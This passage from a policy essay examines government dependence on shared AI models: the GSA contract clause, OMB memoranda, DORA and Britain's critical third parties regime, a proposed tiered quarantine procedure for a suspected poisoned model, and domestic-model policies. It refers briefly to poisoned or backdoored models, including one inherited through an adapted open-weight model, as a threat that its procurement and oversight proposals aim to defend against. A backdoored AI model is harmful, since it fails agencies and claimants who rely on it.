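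It isn't clear who would do this. The government has abolished DSIT, and the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, says this has added to concerns about who is responsible. Officials delayed a separate framework for buying AI from January 2026 to September, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

Departments already have rules about portability. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* that, under the Technology Code of Practice, departments should build with open standards so that systems work together and vendors can't lock them in. Open standards help a department move its documents and data, but they don't ensure that a vendor will warn the department before changing a model, or that the new model will answer claimants' questions as well as the old one did.

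### What American buyers must ask for

Two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the general American rules. M-25-21 covers the use of AI, and M-25-22 covers buying it. On 28 September 2026 GSA added a much more detailed contract clause for language models, which took effect on 19 October.

| | Portability and exit | Notice of model changes | Incidents | What it leaves out |
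|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Agencies must stop "high-impact" uses that don't meet minimum safeguards | Agencies must monitor those uses after launch | No fixed deadline for vendors | Any duty to trace shared lineage |
| M-25-22 | Contract terms against lock-in, including portability | Agencies should seek notice of new AI features | No fixed deadline for vendors | A count of the agencies that share a vendor |
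| GSA clause | Export of government data in open formats, help with migration, and deletion at the end | 30 days before a model is added or replaced; 7 days for a change that weakens safeguards or performance | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates | Lineage, reserved capacity and warnings to other agencies |

The details of the GSA clause come from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), except for the seven-day rule, which comes from Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Judgements about what the clause omits are based on Legal 500's summary of the duties.

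The clause is an improvement for an agency that wants to change vendors. But a contractor that learns its model is being retired has five business days to tell the agency, and the clause doesn't set a minimum notice period for the developer. If the developer gives three weeks' notice, the agency may get only two. Contractors must then make best efforts to provide the successor model, which doesn't help if the agency has to test it first. Agencies should ask for the time between the developer's announcement and the shutdown to be at least as long as their own security approval takes.

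The deletion rule could also destroy evidence. When a contract ends, contractors must delete fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups unless the contracting officer says otherwise in writing. Investigators would need those files if someone discovered a year later that the model had been poisoned. An agency should take its own copies before the contract ends, where the licence allows, and require the vendor to keep the rest for a fixed period.

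The incident rule covers less than it did in June. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the earlier draft covered any incident affecting a contractor that handled government data. The final version covers incidents that affect a model used in the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. This spares agencies many irrelevant reports. But a developer that discovered a poisoned related model it had sold to someone else could argue that it had nothing to report yet.

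The clause fully exempts products that include AI only as an incidental feature. A payroll system with a built-in language model could therefore fall outside the notice rules, though it would still fail if the model did. The central inventory should still include such products.

### Industry's objections

Most companies that sell AI services to the government don't make the underlying model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (August 2026) that these companies can't force a developer to disclose how its model works or to change its standard terms. It asked GSA to excuse contractors when a developer refuses to cooperate. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for other companies' models and urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

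Nvidia raised the opposite concern, that the June draft would place duties on publishers of open models, who may have no contract with the government and never receive its data (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). More than 230 companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, signed a letter saying that open-weight models help customers avoid lock-in.

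GSA narrowed the clause to companies that handle government data, and now asks contractors to use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. It also exempted fully open models, whose training data, code and weights are all published, from having foreign-control rules passed down to them. Models with only their weights published are not exempt. The main contractor remains responsible for the clause as a whole. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that some earlier critics were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

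The coalition has a strong fairness objection, but its remedy would leave agencies without information about the component they are most likely to share. GSA could instead negotiate directly with the developers. A few companies make most of the models that agencies use, and GSA already bargains with them for the whole government through OneGov. One agreement with each developer could cover model lineage, model retirement and warnings to every affected agency. Contractors could then refer to that agreement instead of each negotiating for the same promises.

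In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from AI purchases, according to Collins (2026), in *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report*. OMB had told them to contribute to a shared online repository. Collins writes that internal policies at GSA, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs "prohibit" collecting these lessons. That may be too strong, because GAO recommended that agencies change their policies to require it. Officials also told GAO that they lacked technical experts to judge vendors' proposals. The recommendations Collins describes would help the next buyer avoid a bad contract, but wouldn't reveal that the two buyers shared a base model.

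The United States, unlike Britain, has a public inventory of AI uses. It listed about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. It leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence services. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 largely because it reported research projects it had previously omitted. Because the count can change this much without any change in practice, and most of the listed uses were pilots or hadn't started, the inventory is a poor guide to the government's dependence on AI.

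### What financial regulators do

Banks have the same problem with cloud companies. Each bank can sensibly choose the best one, but if they choose the same company, a fault there can stop payments at many banks at once. The European Union and Britain have given regulators powers over such suppliers.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and the other firms it covers to keep a register of their contracts for technology services, mark those that support critical functions, and give the register to their regulator. Before signing a contract for a critical function, a firm must consider how easily it could replace the supplier and whether it already depends on that company. It also needs an exit plan. The firm must send a first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than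 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

European regulators combine the registers to identify suppliers that matter to the whole financial system. They consider how many firms use a supplier, how hard it would be to replace and what would happen if it failed. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The regulators can inspect these companies, recommend changes and fine them for withholding information.

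Britain's critical third parties regime also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to the financial system, with advice from the financial regulators. A designated supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and to the firms that use the affected services. This reporting duty would fill an important gap in the GSA clause, under which a contractor tells only the officer responsible for one contract.

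Neither regime sets a maximum market share or requires banks to use two suppliers. Both allow concentration but aim to make it visible and safer. This seems a reasonable starting point for governments too, since a forced switch to a worse or badly tested model could do more harm than the concentration. But both regimes are young, and their supervision has not yet been shown to prevent a large shared failure. DORA's register is also based on contracts, so it would show that two banks' suppliers rent space from the same cloud company, but not that one supplier's model was trained on text generated by the other's.

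A bank's regulator doesn't buy the bank's software, but GSA negotiates contracts, runs USAi and writes the rules. If it also kept the inventory, it would be assessing concentration that its own deals had helped to create. The body that keeps the inventory should therefore be separate from the one that negotiates prices.

### Who may order a quarantine

The GSA clause lets the government suspend the use of a model "at any time". Will reported that the June draft would have allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the performance problems. The final wording is convenient in an emergency, but Will mentions no standard of evidence or time limit. A suspension right in each contract also doesn't settle who decides when six agencies use the same model and only one has found a fault.

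The US Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, can already issue emergency directives to federal civilian agencies when it knows of or reasonably suspects a substantial threat to their systems. In December 2020, after attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions at once. A poisoned model would probably also count as a substantial threat. The directives don't bind the Pentagon or the intelligence services, so they would need to agree in advance to follow a matching order.

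In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre mostly advises departments. Ministers could authorise a central security team to direct departments, but councils are independent, so directing them would probably require legislation or a contract term they had already accepted.

The power to suspend a model everywhere needs limits because a central order can cause a shared failure. In the earlier example, about eleven positive scans in twelve were false alarms. If one positive scan were enough to suspend a model everywhere, most orders would stop a clean model, perhaps in twenty services at once. The rules below are a proposal, and the periods are only suggestions.

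| Order | Who decides | Evidence needed | Longest period | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze updates, keep logs and warn other users | A duty officer in the central security team | One credible alarm | 7 days | The agency can object after complying |
| Allow no irreversible action without a person's approval | The head of that team | Two alarms from different kinds of test, or a fault that staff can reproduce | 14 days | The agency can seek an exemption, with an answer in 24 hours |
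| Suspend the model in every agency that shares the fault | The head of the team and a senior official from outside the buying agency | A reproduced fault, and evidence that the other agencies' versions share it | 14 days, renewable by an independent panel | The same for agencies; the vendor gets a review within five working days, then a court |
| Exclude the vendor from future contracts | The procurement authority | A full investigation, with notice to the vendor | As procurement law allows | A court |

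The orders should state what has to stop and let each agency decide how to stop it. In the six-agency case, an order to switch the model off would have caused little disruption at the four agencies with a standby they could trust, but severe disruption at the other two.

DORA gives regulators a comparable power over financial firms. As a last resort, they can make firms suspend their use of a critical supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risks the regulators identified. Regulators must consider whether the suspension would endanger the firms' operations, and give firms time to use their exit plans. That procedure suits a supplier that has ignored recommendations for months, but it would be too slow for a model that was misfiling eviction notices that day. The proposal above therefore lets officials act for a short time and defend the decision afterwards.

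The dispute over Anthropic shows why the vendor needs a quick review. A court took about four weeks to suspend the measures against the company. A wrongful 14-day quarantine would be over before a case like that reached a judge, so a panel with its own technical staff has to hear the vendor first. The vendor should see the failed test, though officials might withhold details of a trigger that attackers could still use elsewhere.

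It also shows why a quarantine order should identify a technical fault. A disagreement about how the government may use a model belongs in contract negotiations. The two are sometimes hard to separate, since the appeals court held that openly training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. Legislators creating quarantine powers would need to specify whether a published restriction is a security fault. Otherwise, officials could use an emergency power to win a contract dispute.

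The central team should pay agencies' extra costs during a quarantine that it orders. Otherwise it could order suspensions at no cost to itself, and agencies, which would have to pay for the overtime, would have a reason to hide the alarms that lead to suspensions. The GSA clause makes vendors liable for some decommissioning costs after a termination for cause, up to 25% of the affected order, but it doesn't cover a precautionary quarantine that proves unnecessary.

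### Shared demand or domestic models

Alan Brown, a professor of digital economy, proposes that Britain should "consolidate demand, diversify supply". In *How to make AI work for Britain*, Computer Weekly's extract from his book, he argues that many departments are separately working out the same requirements for summarising cases or sorting letters. He says they should instead write each requirement once, agree how to measure success, and let several suppliers compete to meet it. Each organisation that spends heavily on AI would also keep a few people with the technical knowledge and authority to refuse a vendor's offer.

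A shared requirement makes it much easier to replace a model. If five suppliers have passed the same tests and use the same data formats, a department that loses one can switch to another. Brown also wants contracts that smaller companies can realistically win, and rules that credit open-weight models for keeping a buyer's options open.

The main weakness is that competition between suppliers doesn't guarantee different models. Five companies could all build on the same base model because it scores best on the government's test, and a mistake in that test would affect every purchase. Buyers would have to ask which base model each product is built on, and sometimes pay more for the second-best bid. Brown says his recommendations need no new money. That may be true of better specifications, but keeping a second model ready would need new money.

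Domestic-model policies address a different risk, that a foreign government will withdraw a model or tamper with it. GSA's first draft, in March 2026, required contractors to use only American AI systems and banned components from non-American companies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) objected that a complete ban would be impractical because modern AI products depend on global supply chains. GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models, and the June draft allowed incidental foreign parts such as open-source software and published research, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause now in force keeps this duty. Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request, MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI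 Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reported.

This preference reduces the risk of foreign interference for American agencies and still leaves them several large vendors to choose from. It did not help them in February 2026, when their own government withdrew an American model.

Britain has a better reason to want a domestic model, because in June 2026 an American order cut off a model that British ministers wanted to keep. The science committee believes that "truly sovereign alternatives" would reduce this weakness and help the economy. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026), the committee drew on work by Aleksei Turobov at Cambridge to argue that sovereignty requires domestic capacity. But if every department had to use one British model, the country would replace a foreign monoculture with a domestic one. The British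 model might also be less capable, and if its developer had adapted an American open-weight model, it could have inherited a backdoor.

The two policies are compatible if the domestic model is one supplier among several. A British government could keep a model on British machines as the standby for identity checks and emergency payments, and let departments choose their own models for drafting letters. The standby could be weaker overall than the best American model, provided it did those few jobs well enough for the weeks or months that a replacement might take. A French or other European model could serve the same purpose if its host was also outside American control, and would probably cost less than training a new one.
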